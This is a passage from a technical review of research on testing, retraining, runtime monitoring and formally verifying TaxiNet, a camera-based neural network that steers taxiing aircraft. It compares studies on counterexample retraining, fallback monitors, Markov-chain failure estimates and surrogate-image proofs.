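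These figures are averages over five experiments, so a single lucky training run would distort them less than it would TaxiNet's figures. Halton sampling did best overall. Dreossi and colleagues attribute this to the variety of its images, and the weak recall after cross-entropy sampling supports their explanation. So in both studies, varied images helped more than images from a search that concentrates on a few kinds of failure.

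The 2018 team also repeated the cycle. Finding enough counterexamples took about 6 hours in the first round, 14 in the second and 26 in the third, and the researchers gave up on the fourth after more than 50 hours. They regard this increase as an informal sign that the network was becoming more trustworthy. Its accuracy on the ordinary test pictures rose slightly. By the same standard, TaxiNet became only about three times harder to falsify, since a random test fails in about one in seven runs with the specialized network, compared with nearly half of runs before.

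The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because the car study never compared counterexamples with an equal number of new, ordinary pictures. It compared them with altered copies of old pictures, which add little new information. The TaxiNet appendix includes the missing comparison, and retraining on ordinary images gave better results. Perhaps ordinary images would have worked well for the car detector too.

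The two studies also added different kinds of images. Each counterexample in the car study was a picture that the network had got wrong. TaxiNet's added images came from places where runs tended to fail, and the network's estimates may have been accurate for many of them. For example, if an aircraft started at 1,350 m and left the runway at the intersection, the estimate may have been accurate for the first image and bad 15 seconds later, but the learned distribution includes only the starting conditions. Capturing images along the failed path would have matched the car study's method more closely.

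### Other attempts to retrain a taxiing network

Byun and colleagues had already tried a targeted approach on two taxiing networks in 2019. They ran each network on the same picture many times, randomly switching off some of its neurons each time, and treated widely scattered outputs as a sign of uncertainty. The pictures that caused the most uncertainty included one taken near an intersection, with no visible centerline. This agrees with the 2020 diagnosis, and the method found the picture without closed-loop tests or the aircraft's true position.

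The researchers then added 400 images to the 40,000 training images and retrained TaxiNet. For comparison, they also retrained it with 400 images chosen at random. They counted an estimate as correct if its average error was below 0.25, on an output scale of −1 to 1.

| Network | Before | 400 random pictures | 400 most uncertain pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet | 97.73% | 99.86% | 99.84% or 99.89% |
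| SimpleNet | 90.53% | 99.05% | 99.71% or 99.56% |

The two figures in the last column come from measuring uncertainty with 10 or 100 repetitions per picture. Choosing the pictures carefully made no real difference for MobileNet. For SimpleNet, random pictures gained more than eight points, and careful choice added about half a point more. Byun and colleagues acknowledge that they could not repeat the retraining often enough for proper statistics. These are also scores on single images, so they don't show whether an aircraft would have stayed closer to the line. Still, as with TaxiNet, most of the improvement came from a modest number of images from the right range of conditions.

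In 2024, Chakraborty and colleagues made the most direct later attempt at retraining, using the unsafe starting states they had computed for a taxiing network. They collected images from those states on the Grant County runway, in the morning and at night under clear skies, and added them to the network's original training data. After one round of further training, the unsafe set had shrunk by 20%. The network's average error also fell by 10% over 125 random runs on a runway in Atlanta that had contributed no failure images. At least part of the improvement therefore carried over to a different place, which makes this a tougher check than the 2020 team's.

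The 20% measures something different from TaxiNet's larger reductions. The unsafe set includes starting positions so close to the edge that the aircraft can't be saved even with perfect estimates, and retraining can't remove those positions from the set.

Retraining ran into much the same difficulties as in 2020. Chakraborty and colleagues had to include extra copies of the failure images so that the network would learn from them, while keeping enough ordinary images to preserve what it had already learned. This only partly worked. On the Atlanta runway, the retrained network failed from some starts that the old one had handled. It also still failed where another runway merged from the right, which none of the added images showed. The 2020 network, which was quite different and was retrained by another team, also had trouble where runways meet.

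In *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees*, Ma, Wu and colleagues (2025) built safeguards against forgetting into the training itself. Their network, which turns an image directly into a steering command, first learns to imitate a conventional controller. Later training penalizes the network for departing from the commands of a saved copy of this first version. Each batch of training data mixes starting states drawn evenly from the whole range with states from a list of the hardest cases, those where the aircraft's possible positions spread out fastest. The list changes during training, so harder starting states can replace those the network has learned to handle.

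TaxiNet's failure images, by contrast, came from one distribution that stayed fixed as the network improved. Ma and colleagues tested their method on a taxiing task in X-Plane and on two lane-following tasks for cars. In all three, the network kept its ordinary performance, and the team could guarantee safety from a larger share of starting points than with three competing methods. The guarantee relies on a learned model of the camera images, in grayscale at 8 by 16 pixels, so it is a different kind of result from a pass rate in the simulator. The team reports no version without the changing list, so it is unclear how much the list contributed compared with the rest of the method.

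*RefineFly* (2026), a study of a model that flies a drone according to natural-language instructions, suggests that a better way to measure retraining is to count both the tasks that improve and the tasks that get worse. It compares two versions of the model on identical tasks. On familiar maps, the version trained with a continually updated memory of failed tasks succeeded at 304 tasks that the other had failed, but failed at 190 that the other had completed. The 8-point rise in the success rate doesn't show how many tasks got worse. On unfamiliar maps, there was a trade-off.

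Fremont and colleagues could have done the same by running the Halton and specialized networks on the same 4,000 conditions. The rise from 83% to 86% might mean that 3% of runs improved and none got worse, or that 10% improved and 7% got worse. Since the specialized network did worse over much of the runway, some runs that used to pass must now fail. Those runs would worry a safety engineer most, because they fail under conditions where earlier tests passed.

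No one appears to have published a second round of falsification and retraining for Boeing's own network. Two later taxiing studies address errors in the small Stanford network by other means. *GUARDIAN* (2026) adds a filter that corrects the steering when the aircraft might leave the runway, and *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) uses a learned image model to check which starting states are safe.

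## Detecting bad conditions while the aircraft is taxiing

Even the best retrained network failed 14% of its tests, including some at the intersection, where the image doesn't show the line. When engineers can't remove such failures, they can still try to detect the conditions that cause them. A runtime monitor checks during operation whether the network is trustworthy. If it isn't, the monitor triggers a fallback, in which the aircraft slows down, stops, or hands control to a person or a simpler system.

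Torfah and colleagues describe a common arrangement, the Simplex architecture. It has an advanced controller that performs well but that nobody can certify, a simple controller with verified behavior, and a decision module that switches between them. Taxiing suits this approach because the simple controller can just brake. But it helps only if the monitor and the simple controller are easier to verify than the network, and Cofer lists this requirement as a potential problem.

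### A monitor learned from 500 simulations

Torfah and colleagues built their monitor from 500 simulations of TaxiNet. They used the 2020 scenario program and the 10-second requirement, but loosened the limit from 1.5 m to 2.5 m.

Each run was cut into short segments, and each segment was labeled by what happened afterwards. The label skips the 5 time steps after the segment, called the "prediction horizon", to leave time for a handover. A segment counts as safe if the requirement held in at least 8 of the 10 steps after that. For example, the label for a segment ending at step 20 depends on steps 26 to 35. Allowing two bad steps keeps brief violations from setting off alarms.

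The team then trained a decision tree to predict the labels. Time of day, clouds, rain and starting position have 3,072 combinations even when divided into coarse categories, so 500 runs leave most of them untested and the tree has to generalize. It will make mistakes, and the team weighted the training to favor false alarms over missed detections.

Suppose one branch of the tree contains 100 segments, 20 of which led to trouble. Labeling the branch safe makes 20 errors and labeling it dangerous makes 80, so an ordinary tree would label it safe. If a missed danger counts five times as much as a false alarm, the safe label has a weighted error of 100 and the dangerous label 80, so the tree raises an alarm. Torfah and colleagues report that their weighting produced more false alarms but fewer misses when the aircraft left the runway.

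The first monitor used only the weather, the time of day, and the starting position and heading. The team advises against using the camera image or the network's output, since the monitor is meant to check those. The monitor raised alarms mainly between noon and 6 pm under a clear sky, and far fewer on very cloudy afternoons. Training the tree revealed this pattern without anyone having to read plots, and it agrees with the shadow diagnosis of 2020.

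The team doesn't mention alarms in the early morning, which is odd because the original 2020 network consistently failed then. The looser limit may have let those runs pass, or the team may have monitored a different version of the network.

### Skid marks near the 1,000-foot markers

Even with the first monitor, the aircraft left the runway in many simulations, near the markers 1,000 feet (305 m) down the runway. A long stretch of black skid marks covered the centerline there, and TaxiNet's estimates were wrong. The first monitor could not have detected this because its inputs stay the same throughout a run.

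The second monitor also received information about skid marks over the last 10 time steps. It raised an alarm after 10 steps on a stretch with skid marks, and a simple program standing in for a human pilot then steered the aircraft back to the centerline. TaxiNet resumed control once the aircraft had left the skid marks. Torfah and colleagues illustrate the improvement with example runs, but give no rates of false alarms, missed failures or runway departures for either monitor.

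In 2020, an artificial tire mark made almost no difference. Both results can be true because a single mark hides little of the line and the aircraft soon passes it. At 5 m/s, the aircraft crosses a 5 m mark in one second, and the controller can correct a brief error afterwards. A 100 m stretch takes 20 seconds, which is long enough for a series of bad estimates to take the aircraft off the runway. Torfah and colleagues also distinguish between small patches, from which the aircraft recovers, and long ones.

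The 2020 tests probably did not include the long marks. If they had, the original network's scores should have dipped for starts shortly before 305 m, but the only large dip was at the intersection.

### Checking the network against other sensors

Another kind of monitor measures the aircraft's position without the network and intervenes if the aircraft gets too close to the edge. Collins Aerospace demonstrated such a system for the taxiing task.

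Cofer describes four monitors:

| Monitor | What it does | When the system uses it |
|---|---|---|
| GPS | Estimates the CTE by adding up velocity readings | First choice |
| Computer vision | Finds the painted line by conventional edge and pattern detection | When GPS is missing or less accurate; also resets the GPS position |
| Inertial | Estimates the CTE by adding up acceleration readings | When the other two are unavailable |
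| Network confidence | Checks whether the camera image resembles the training data | To recover after the aircraft has slowed or stopped |

The order makes sense because small sensor errors accumulate. After a minute, a steady velocity error of 5 cm/s puts the position estimate off by 3 m, and a steady acceleration error of 1 cm/s² puts it off by 18 m. The inertial monitor is therefore useful only for short gaps.

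A "contingency manager" uses the best available estimate to command the aircraft to continue at normal speed, slow down or stop. The choice depends on where the aircraft is and where it would come to rest if it braked. Slowing down first can avoid an unneeded stop because it allows time for the network's estimate to improve and the monitors' confidence to increase. It also shortens the stopping distance, which is proportional to the square of the speed. Braking at 1 m/s², an aircraft needs 12.5 m to stop from 5 m/s but about 3 m from 2.5 m/s.

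Collins tested the system with networks it had deliberately trained badly. It ran the morning-only network at 4 pm and the afternoon-only network at noon. In both cases the monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. Cofer's slides show individual runs but don't report how many runs, departures or unnecessary stops there were, so they demonstrate that the design can catch a bad network but not how reliably.

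These cases were also fairly easy for the monitors, because GPS works equally well at any hour. A GPS outage at a runway intersection would be harder. The computer-vision monitor needs the same painted line as the network, so the system might have to rely on the inertial estimate alone.

The team used formal specifications to generate the software that selects monitors and issues commands, with proofs that the software is correct. These proofs cover the switching logic, but they can't guarantee that the GPS receiver's estimate of its error is right.

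### Switching between two networks

He and Schumann let the aircraft try a second network before it falls back. Their monitor, R2U2, reads signals such as the network's estimates, the image brightness and the local time about once a second. It checks them against 28 rules, many of which use limits from SYSAI's analysis. For example, the estimates should not freeze or jump around, and an aircraft near the right edge should not keep pointing further right.

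Some of the rules determine which of the two networks the system uses. Each network is weaker on one side of the centerline, so the monitor switches between them according to the cross-track error (CTE). If a speck of dirt appears on a critical part of the lens, the monitor switches to the network that is less sensitive to dirt. Another rule limits how often the system may switch.

The analysis before operation helps a monitor judge whether dirt is dangerous. Dirt is harmless in most places, so a monitor that shut the network down at the first speck would cause many false alarms. In an earlier version, He and colleagues used a conventional algorithm to locate the dirt, compared its position with SYSAI's map of sensitive areas, and raised an alarm only if the risk was high and persisted.

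The switching rules use the active network's own estimate of CTE. If that estimate puts the aircraft on the wrong side of the centerline, the monitor may choose the wrong network. He and Schumann add a navigation sensor such as GPS to help, but do not treat its readings as verified.

Ignoring short disturbances also delays alarms. One rule from the earlier version raises an alarm if a heading error above 10° lasts more than 10 seconds. At 5 m/s, an aircraft pointing 10° away from the centerline moves 8.7 m sideways in that time, so on a runway whose edge is 10 m from the centerline, the alarm could come just before the aircraft leaves the pavement. Other rules would have to detect the problem sooner.

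The time-of-day rule, which allows operation only from 9 am to 2:30 pm, is easy to check but imprecise. It rules out cloudy afternoons, when there is no strong shadow. It also allows operation from 2 pm to 2:30 pm, when He and Schumann say performance has already dropped.

They report no runs with the switch active. The expected benefit comes from tests of each network separately.

### Learning which images lead to failure

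Gupta, Chakraborty and Bansal (2023), in *Detecting and Mitigating System-Level Anomalies of Vision-Based Controllers*, found that large errors in the estimates of Stanford's small network were a poor predictor of runway departures. From some starting positions the aircraft recovered even though the estimates were far off, while from others a small error grew until the aircraft left the runway.

Disagreement between networks did not work well as a warning sign either. The team trained five versions of the network and treated widely scattered estimates as a warning. This method missed some dangerous positions, where all five networks gave similar but wrong estimates, and raised false alarms in some safe positions near the middle of the runway, where the estimates were scattered.

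Gupta and colleagues therefore trained an image classifier to predict, from the image alone, whether the aircraft would leave the runway. To create the training data, they computed the unsafe starting states for three runways, at 9 am and 9 pm, under clear and overcast skies. They then rendered 240,000 images and labeled each by whether its starting state was unsafe. In tests at 5 pm, which included two runways it had not trained on, the classifier flagged 90% to 97% of the images that led to failure.

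In the 2024 extension, Chakraborty and colleagues set the alarm threshold so that the classifier would flag 99.5% of a set of failure images it had not trained on. With this threshold, the classifier raised an alarm whenever it gave an image at least a 1.9% probability of failure. This method, conformal prediction, guarantees the same recall on new images if they come from the same mix of conditions. The table gives averages over five runways in the evening, a time of day missing from the training images.

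| Alarm threshold | Failure images flagged (recall) | All images classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 50% probability of failure | 98.0% | 94.3% |
| Calibrated on the training conditions | 99.2% | 89.8% |
| Recalibrated with images from the test conditions | 99.5% | 87.3% |

The calibrated detector fell slightly short of 99.5% because the evening and the new runways did not meet the condition that the guarantee depends on. False alarms were a bigger problem. At San Francisco, the detector caught 99.9% of failure images but classified only 72% of all images correctly under a clear sky and 70% under clouds. Since it missed almost no failures, more than a quarter of all images must have caused false alarms.

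The detector also missed failures on a test runway whose yellow lines caused the taxiing network to make errors. No runway in the training set had such lines, so the detector had the same gap in its training as a retrained network would have had.

### Braking in time

Whenever the detector flags an image, the fallback reduces the aircraft's speed by 0.01 m/s. Normal control resumes at the first image the detector does not flag. On one runway, the fallback cut the share of unsafe starting states from 25.75% to 18.24% in the 2023 version and to 14.83% in the 2024 version.

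The braking is gentle, which may explain why so many unsafe states remain. At 25 images a second, an aircraft moving at 5 m/s needs 20 seconds and 50 m to stop, even if the detector flags every image. The main analysis in the 2024 paper covers only 10 seconds. If the fallback analysis covers the same period, some of the starts that became "safe" may have led to a departure later.

Chakraborty and colleagues also tried steering by GPS whenever the detector raised an alarm, and the unsafe set shrank significantly. They simulated GPS error as independent random noise with a standard deviation of 1 m, so errors in opposite directions largely canceled. A real receiver can be off in the same direction for a while, which would keep the aircraft to one side of the line.

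*Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) describes a controller that plans several steps ahead and chooses a command only if the aircraft could then brake to a halt within 6 m of the centerline, allowing for wind and ordinary errors in the network's estimates. The braking plan needs only the aircraft's measured speed, so it still works when the camera is useless.

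The perception network was trained on 40,000 images from clear mornings. In 20 simulated runs, rain began after 20 seconds, and without a fallback the aircraft left the runway every time. A monitor that checked the weather only at the start would have missed the rain.

The alarm comes from an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then tries to reconstruct it. It reconstructs unfamiliar images badly, so a large reconstruction error suggests that the perception network may be unreliable too. Sinha and colleagues used 100 runs to set the alarm threshold and 900 to test it. They counted the estimates as faulty if the CTE was wrong by more than 1.3 m or the HE by more than 7°.

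With a 10% risk of a late alarm allowed, the aircraft never went beyond the 6 m limit. Even at 5%, there were almost no alarms in runs without faulty estimates. Yet up to a fifth of the stops were unnecessary, because the aircraft would have stayed within the limit anyway. The alarms usually followed a real fault in the estimates, but not every fault takes the aircraft beyond the limit.

With n calibration runs that contain a fault, the method can't certify a risk below 1/(n + 1). Nineteen faulty runs are enough for 5%, but a risk of one in a million would take almost a million. The guarantee also requires the weather in operation to follow the same mix as in the calibration runs.

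### The cost of stopping

An aircraft stopped on a runway may block other aircraft, and Cofer lists avoiding unnecessary stops as a goal alongside staying on the pavement. A stopped aircraft may also be unable to restart. Sinha and colleagues' system cannot return to normal control after an alarm. Gupta and colleagues' detector allows a return to normal control, but a stationary aircraft's camera keeps capturing the same scene, so a false alarm could leave the aircraft stopped until the light changes or somebody intervenes.

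*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* measures this trade-off on a version of the task with a small simulated robot. The network outputs a set of possible positions, large enough to include the true one with a chosen probability. The robot may go left, right or straight only if that action is safe for every position in the set, and it is stuck if no action qualifies.

At a probability of 95%, the robot left the taxiway or turned too far less often than when it relied on a single estimate, and it completed its run more often. At 99% and 99.5%, there were still fewer such failures, but the robot got stuck so often that it completed fewer runs than without the extra caution. These results come from calculations on a simplified model with 15 possible positions and headings, so the best setting for an aircraft could be quite different.

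### Conditions the aircraft can't measure

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) divides monitors into three types, using runway detection during landing as its example. The first checks the operating conditions, the second checks for inputs unlike the training data, and the third checks for odd behavior in the network itself. The paper recommends combining all three.

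A monitor's rule about operating conditions is easy to understand, but the aircraft has to be able to measure those conditions. A clock can supply the time of day, but skid marks are much harder to detect. The simulator can report exactly where they are, whereas a real aircraft would need an up-to-date map or another detector, probably one that uses the camera. Torfah and colleagues stress that a monitor may use only data available in operation, but they don't explain how an aircraft would obtain that data.

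A detector that uses only the camera image avoids this problem but depends more on the simulator's graphics. An autoencoder trained on X-Plane images might flag every real photograph as unfamiliar and stop the aircraft constantly. A classifier might raise too many alarms or too few.

Recalibrating on real images could help, but this is easier for some methods than others. The method of Chakraborty and colleagues requires images from positions that lead to a runway departure, and engineers can't safely test for departures with a real aircraft. The method of Sinha and colleagues requires only runs in which the estimates become faulty, and an accurate position sensor can detect the fault and trigger the brakes while the aircraft is still near the centerline.

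## Computing failure probabilities and proving safety

A monitor can stop an aircraft that is in trouble, but engineers also need to know how often that will happen. Passing every test does not rule out regular failures in use. Suppose a future version of TaxiNet stayed on the runway in all 4,000 random tests. If its true runway departure rate is p, the chance of 4,000 clean runs is (1 − p)^4000. That chance falls to 5% at p = 0.00075, so at 95% confidence the rate could still be as high as 0.075%, or one departure in about 1,300 runs. An airport with 100 such runs a day could have one every two weeks.

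If no run fails, the upper bound on the failure probability is roughly 3 divided by the number of runs. Getting it below one in a million would require 3 million runs without a failure, or 25,000 hours of simulated taxiing. The runs must also be independent random draws from the scenario program, which rules out cross-entropy searches and adaptive stress testing.

Two groups of researchers have tried to avoid this problem. One uses the network's errors on single images to calculate the probability that the aircraft leaves the runway. The other replaces the camera with a mathematical model and tries to prove that the aircraft cannot leave the runway.

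### From single-image errors to a departure probability

Păsăreanu and colleagues use a Markov chain, a model in which a system moves between a limited number of states and the chance of each move depends only on the current state.

A toy model of the aircraft has three states: on the line, to one side of it, or off the taxiway. An aircraft on the line stays there 90% of the time and drifts to the side the other 10%, when the network makes a mistake. An aircraft to the side returns to the line 80% of the time and leaves the taxiway 20% of the time, after which it stays off.

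| Moves | On the line | To one side | Off the taxiway |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| 2 | 89% | 9% | 2% |
| 3 | 87.3% | 8.9% | 3.8% |
| 4 | 85.7% | 8.7% | 5.6% |

Each row is calculated from the one above. For example, the chance of being on the line after two moves is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.89. The calculation needs no simulator, and it gives the probability of rare events as easily as common ones.

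For the real network, Păsăreanu and colleagues divided the 16 m width of the taxiway into five bands of 3.2 m and the heading into three ranges (left, roughly straight and right). They then ran 11,108 labeled images from Boeing through the 24-layer network and counted how often it confused one band with another. These are the results for the CTE:

| True position | Images | Estimated far left | Left | Center | Right | Far right |
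|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far left | 398 | 25.4% | 36.4% | 38.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Left | 2,693 | 0.4% | 36.8% | 62.7% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Center | 4,084 | 0% | 1.0% | 84.2% | 14.8% | 0% |
| Right | 3,304 | 0% | 0.1% | 33.9% | 65.8% | 0.2% |
| Far right | 629 | 0% | 0% | 24.0% | 40.4% | 35.6% |

Most of the network's errors place the aircraft closer to the center than it is, which is dangerous because the controller then corrects too little. Păsăreanu and colleagues suggest this happens because the training images came mainly from aircraft following the line. The network confused the left and right bands in only eight images.

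When the aircraft was pointing left, the network recognized this 95.7% of the time, but when it was pointing right, the network did so only 51.6% of the time. The team suspects that the camera's position caused the difference.

A simple controller and a simple set of movement rules complete the chain. At each move the aircraft turns left, turns right or keeps its heading, and it can cross at most one band. An aircraft that starts centered and straight therefore needs at least three bad moves to leave the taxiway. The probabilities in Păsăreanu and colleagues' published code give the chance of each one on the right side:

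| Move | State before the move | Bad move | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Centered, straight | Turns right | 26.6% |
| 2 | Right, pointing right | Keeps its heading | 19.9% |
| 3 | Far right, pointing right | Keeps its heading | 17.2% |

The first figure comes mostly from the network estimating that the aircraft is pointing left in 30.4% of the images where it is pointing straight, which makes the controller turn the aircraft right. The product of the three chances is 0.91%. The same calculation for the left side gives about 0.006%, so nearly all departures within three moves would be on the right.

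The team also modeled a runtime check built from Prophecy's rules about the network's neurons. The check rejected 17.9% of the images. On the rest, accuracy rose from 62% to 66% for CTE bands and from 70% to 76% for heading ranges. These modest gains cut the three-move departure probability from 0.91% to about 0.4%, because the improvements at each move multiply.

These figures describe the simplified model, which uses a different controller from Boeing's and treats an aircraft 1.5 m left of the line the same as one 1.5 m right of it. Păsăreanu and colleagues report that Boeing was more interested in the trends than in the exact probabilities, and used the confusion tables to guide retraining.

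### How far to trust the percentages

The team's confidence intervals account for one source of error, the limited number of images. With 398 images from the far left, a measured rate of 38.2% could be off by about 5 percentage points. A zero in the table is also uncertain, because by the same rule as for clean test runs, the true rate could be as high as about 0.75% even with no errors in 398 images.

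Calculating the intervals turned out to be hard. The model-checking program PRISM evaluated 30 steps in less than a tenth of a second, but the program for confidence intervals could not get past four within two hours. Even then the team had to leave out every confusion that never occurred in the data. (In a smaller case that it could compute both ways, leaving them out made little difference.)

The chain also treats successive errors as independent, a problem that more images would not fix. Suppose a network is wrong on 10% of images along most of a runway, but on 90% at an intersection that takes up 7.5% of its length. Its average error rate is 16%, so a chain built on the average gives a 0.4% chance of three wrong estimates in a row. The true chance is 0.1% on the ordinary stretch and 73% at the intersection, or 5.6% overall, so the chain's result is too low by a factor of 14 even though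 the average error rate is correct.

The runtime check has the same weakness. In the model, the system takes another picture whenever the check fails, and it aborts after ten failures in a row. If the pictures are independent, the chance of ten failures in a row is 0.179^10, about 3 in 100 million. But a second picture from the same spot would contain the same shadow or the same missing line, so a real system would probably abort far more often.

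Păsăreanu and colleagues explicitly assume that the images are independent samples that represent operation and that conditions do not shift over time. They also treat errors in CTE and HE as independent of each other. They call the result an "average-case" analysis rather than a worst-case one.

### Separate chains for bright and dark

Some of the same researchers later relaxed two of these assumptions in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025). They divided Boeing's images into bright and dark sets and built a separate chain for each. They also counted confusions for CTE and HE jointly.

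The network put the heading in the right range for 91.25% of the bright images but only 53.87% of the dark ones. The next table gives the probability of an error over two stretches of 20 steps. An error means that the aircraft is more than 8 m off the line or more than 35° off its direction. The calculation assumes that the aircraft has at least a 90% chance of starting centered and straight, and it assigns the remaining probability to the worst starting states.

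| Light in the two stretches | Highest probability of an error |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% |
| All images pooled | 30.7% |

The earlier method would have given the pooled figure, which is ten times too high for an aircraft that taxis only in good light and much too low for one that taxis only in poor light. The result also fits the 2020 dim-light diagnosis, although it comes from stored images analyzed differently.

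Watson and colleagues can also bound the risk when the order of bright and dark stretches is unknown. They look for a condition on the aircraft's starting state that keeps the chance of an error in the next stretch below some limit ε, whether that stretch is bright or dark, and that still holds at the end of the stretch if no error has occurred. The chance of an error in k stretches is then at most 1 − (1 − ε)^k. For TaxiNet they found such a condition with ε = 0.306, so the bound is 31% for one stretch, 52% for two and 84% for five. A bound of 84% is useless as evidence of safety, but the method would work equally well for a better network. Watson and colleagues advise treating the high probabilities with caution because the models are so simplified.

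Within each chain the errors are still independent. A picture from a clear afternoon presumably counts as bright whether or not the aircraft's shadow falls across it, so the average for good light obscures the shadow problem.

Conditions may also shift to ones in neither set. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to check for that. The method gives each error probability a range instead of a single value and calculates the worst case within the ranges. When the system moves to a new environment, the method uses new data to estimate how likely the new error rates are to fall within the old ranges. If that is unlikely, the old safety figure no longer applies. The method was tested on an artificial navigation task and a simulated car climbing a hill, but not on taxiing.

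### A learned model in place of the camera

Proving safety for every possible path requires defining every image the controller could receive. Nobody can write down which arrangements of pixels look like a runway, so Katz and colleagues trained a surrogate model to generate the images.

Katz and colleagues collected 10,000 X-Plane images at random positions and headings within a 200 m stretch of runway 04 at Grant County, starting about 300 m along the runway. They used these images to train a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which two networks are trained against each other. The generator produces images, and the discriminator classifies images as real or generated. The generator's inputs were the CTE, the HE and two extra numbers, called latent variables, that account for other differences between images taken at the same CTE and HE, mainly how much of a centerline dash is in view.

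The team then joined the generator to Stanford's small perception network. The combined network takes four numbers instead of a camera image and outputs position estimates. A verifier therefore has to search only four dimensions instead of 128, one for each pixel in the small images. The first generator was still too complicated for the verification software, so the team trained a simpler network, with four layers of 256 neurons, to imitate it.

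The proof divides all positions up to 11 m from the line and all headings up to 30° into 128 × 128 cells, each about 17 cm by 0.47°. For every cell, the verifier finds the largest and smallest steering angles that any picture from the generator could cause.

Suppose one cell covers CTEs from 2.06 to 2.23 m and headings from 0 to 0.47°, and the steering angle lies between −2.5° and −1° (bounds invented for this example). Under the equations from the first section, after a one-second step the aircraft must be between 2.06 and 2.28 m from the line, with a heading between −2.5° and −0.53°. That region overlaps ten cells, and the proof assumes the aircraft could be in any of them.

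Once the computer has this list for every cell, it works backward from the runway's edge, 10 m from the centerline. A cell is suspect if it lies beyond the edge or if any cell on its list is suspect. An aircraft that starts in any other cell provably stays on the runway, at least when the pictures come from the generator. The result is inconclusive for suspect cells, because some of the listed cells may be unreachable in reality.

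Katz and colleagues proved that the aircraft is safe if it starts anywhere across the runway with a reasonably small heading error. On the runway, their analysis was inconclusive only for starts near the edge and pointing away from the centerline, where the aircraft probably has no time to turn. They also proved that from any start within 10 m and 10° of the centerline, the aircraft reaches a region near the center within 16 seconds and stays there.

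This method lets the latent variables take any values at every step, so the proof doesn't assume that errors are independent. It holds whether an image causes one error or twenty in a row. But it also covers sequences that could never happen, such as a dash that jumps back and forth, so the method can flag a safe starting state as possibly unsafe.

### Getting rid of false alarms in the proof

Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, traced the unreachable cells to two causes.

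One source of overestimation arises within a single step. In the example above, the upper limit for the new heading combines the largest old heading, 0.47°, with the weakest correction, −1°. These rarely occur together, because the controller generally corrects more when the heading is larger. Cai, Fan and Bak keep track of which steering angle goes with which position by analyzing the generator, the network and the aircraft's motion as one unit, a method they call composition.

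The other cause is rounding. After each step, the old method marks a whole cell as reachable even if the aircraft could reach only a corner of it, and the next step starts from the whole cell. Unrolling addresses this by joining two steps into one larger calculation and rounding only at the end.

| Method | Cells reachable from one cell after two steps | Cells in the final region |
|---|---|---|
| Katz and colleagues' method | 55 | 661 |
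| Composition | 40 | 383 |
| Composition and two-step unrolling | 25 | 240 |

The final region is where the aircraft can be once it has settled near the line. The older method's region is 175% larger than the best one, and the excess is entirely an artifact of the calculation.

This precision took 51 hours of computing in total for the one-step version and 3,955 hours, or about five and a half months on a single machine, for the two-step version. The older method was already good enough for the original problem, so the extra accuracy mattered only in harder variants. When Cai and colleagues doubled the width and height of the cells, only the two-step version could still prove that the aircraft stayed on the runway. With a controller that returned to the line more slowly, both new versions succeeded and the older method failed.

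Composition can also fail for reasons unrelated to the aircraft. In Cai and colleagues' first attempt, the software's loose bounds on the steering angle extended past 90°, where the tangent in the equations of motion becomes infinite. They had to switch to a more exact method of analysis.

### In what sense the taxiing problem is solved

By September 2026, researchers considered the taxiing benchmark solved. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* notes that earlier teams had verified it and identifies the remaining open benchmark as emergency braking, in which a car must stop before an obstacle. Its procedure settles every starting cell in the grayscale braking problem, where Cai and colleagues had left 38% undecided, and more than 80% of those in the color version.

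The proofs cover only a system made up of Stanford's small network, a steering law and a generator of 8-by-16-pixel images. They don't apply to Boeing's network, which takes in nearly 1,700 times as many numbers per image. They also use a limit of 10 m rather than Boeing's 1.5 m.

Even for the small system, safety doesn't hold from every start in the benchmark. The formal definition allows any start within 10 m of the centerline and 10° of its direction, and counts anything beyond 10 m as a failure. An aircraft that starts at exactly 10 m and points 10° outward crosses the limit at once, whatever the network estimates. With perfect estimates, it would go about 36 cm past the limit before turning back. The teams have proved that the aircraft converges on the centerline from every allowed start, and that it never crosses the limit from most of them.

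The 2026 paper's contribution to taxiing is a better image generator. World models are networks that learn to produce the observations a system would receive from its surroundings. According to the same paper, Geng and colleagues used one for closed-loop verification in 2025, but it produced only one image for each state, so a proof could not cover variation in conditions. The 2026 version adds latent variables that, unlike a GAN's, have a physical meaning. In the color braking problem, the variable is the sun's height, from 0° to 90°, so an engineer can tell which conditions the result covers.

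On 1,002 taxiing images that the world model had not seen, its pixel error was 21% lower than that of Katz and colleagues' simplified generator, which has about the same number of parameters. If anything, the comparison favored the older generator, which had seen those images in training. However, the paper does not repeat the taxiing proof with the new model. The new model was also trained on Katz and colleagues' original images, so its pictures are sharper but cover no additional weather, time of day or stretch of runway.

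### What a surrogate leaves out

A proof about generated pictures applies to the simulator only if the generator can produce every picture that the simulator can. Katz and colleagues measured how close the generator came to this by finding the nearest generated picture to each training image. The measure is useful for choosing between generators, and it identified one that left out large parts of the centerline dashes. But it uses only the training images, so it can't reveal a problem that never appears in them.

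After the first verification results, the team also narrowed the range of the latent variables from ±1 to ±0.8, because pictures near the ends of the range had odd defects. The change was reasonable and barely affected how well the pictures matched the training images, but it made the set of pictures under test depend partly on what had caused trouble in verification.

The small network's safety guarantee is local. Using reachability analysis, Chakraborty and Bansal found that the same network and steering law took the aircraft off the same runway from a start about 110 m along, where a side marking caused the network to err. If both teams measured from the same end, Katz and colleagues' images began almost 200 m beyond that point, so their generator never learned to draw the marking, and the proof and the failure can both be correct.

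### Shadows and intersections

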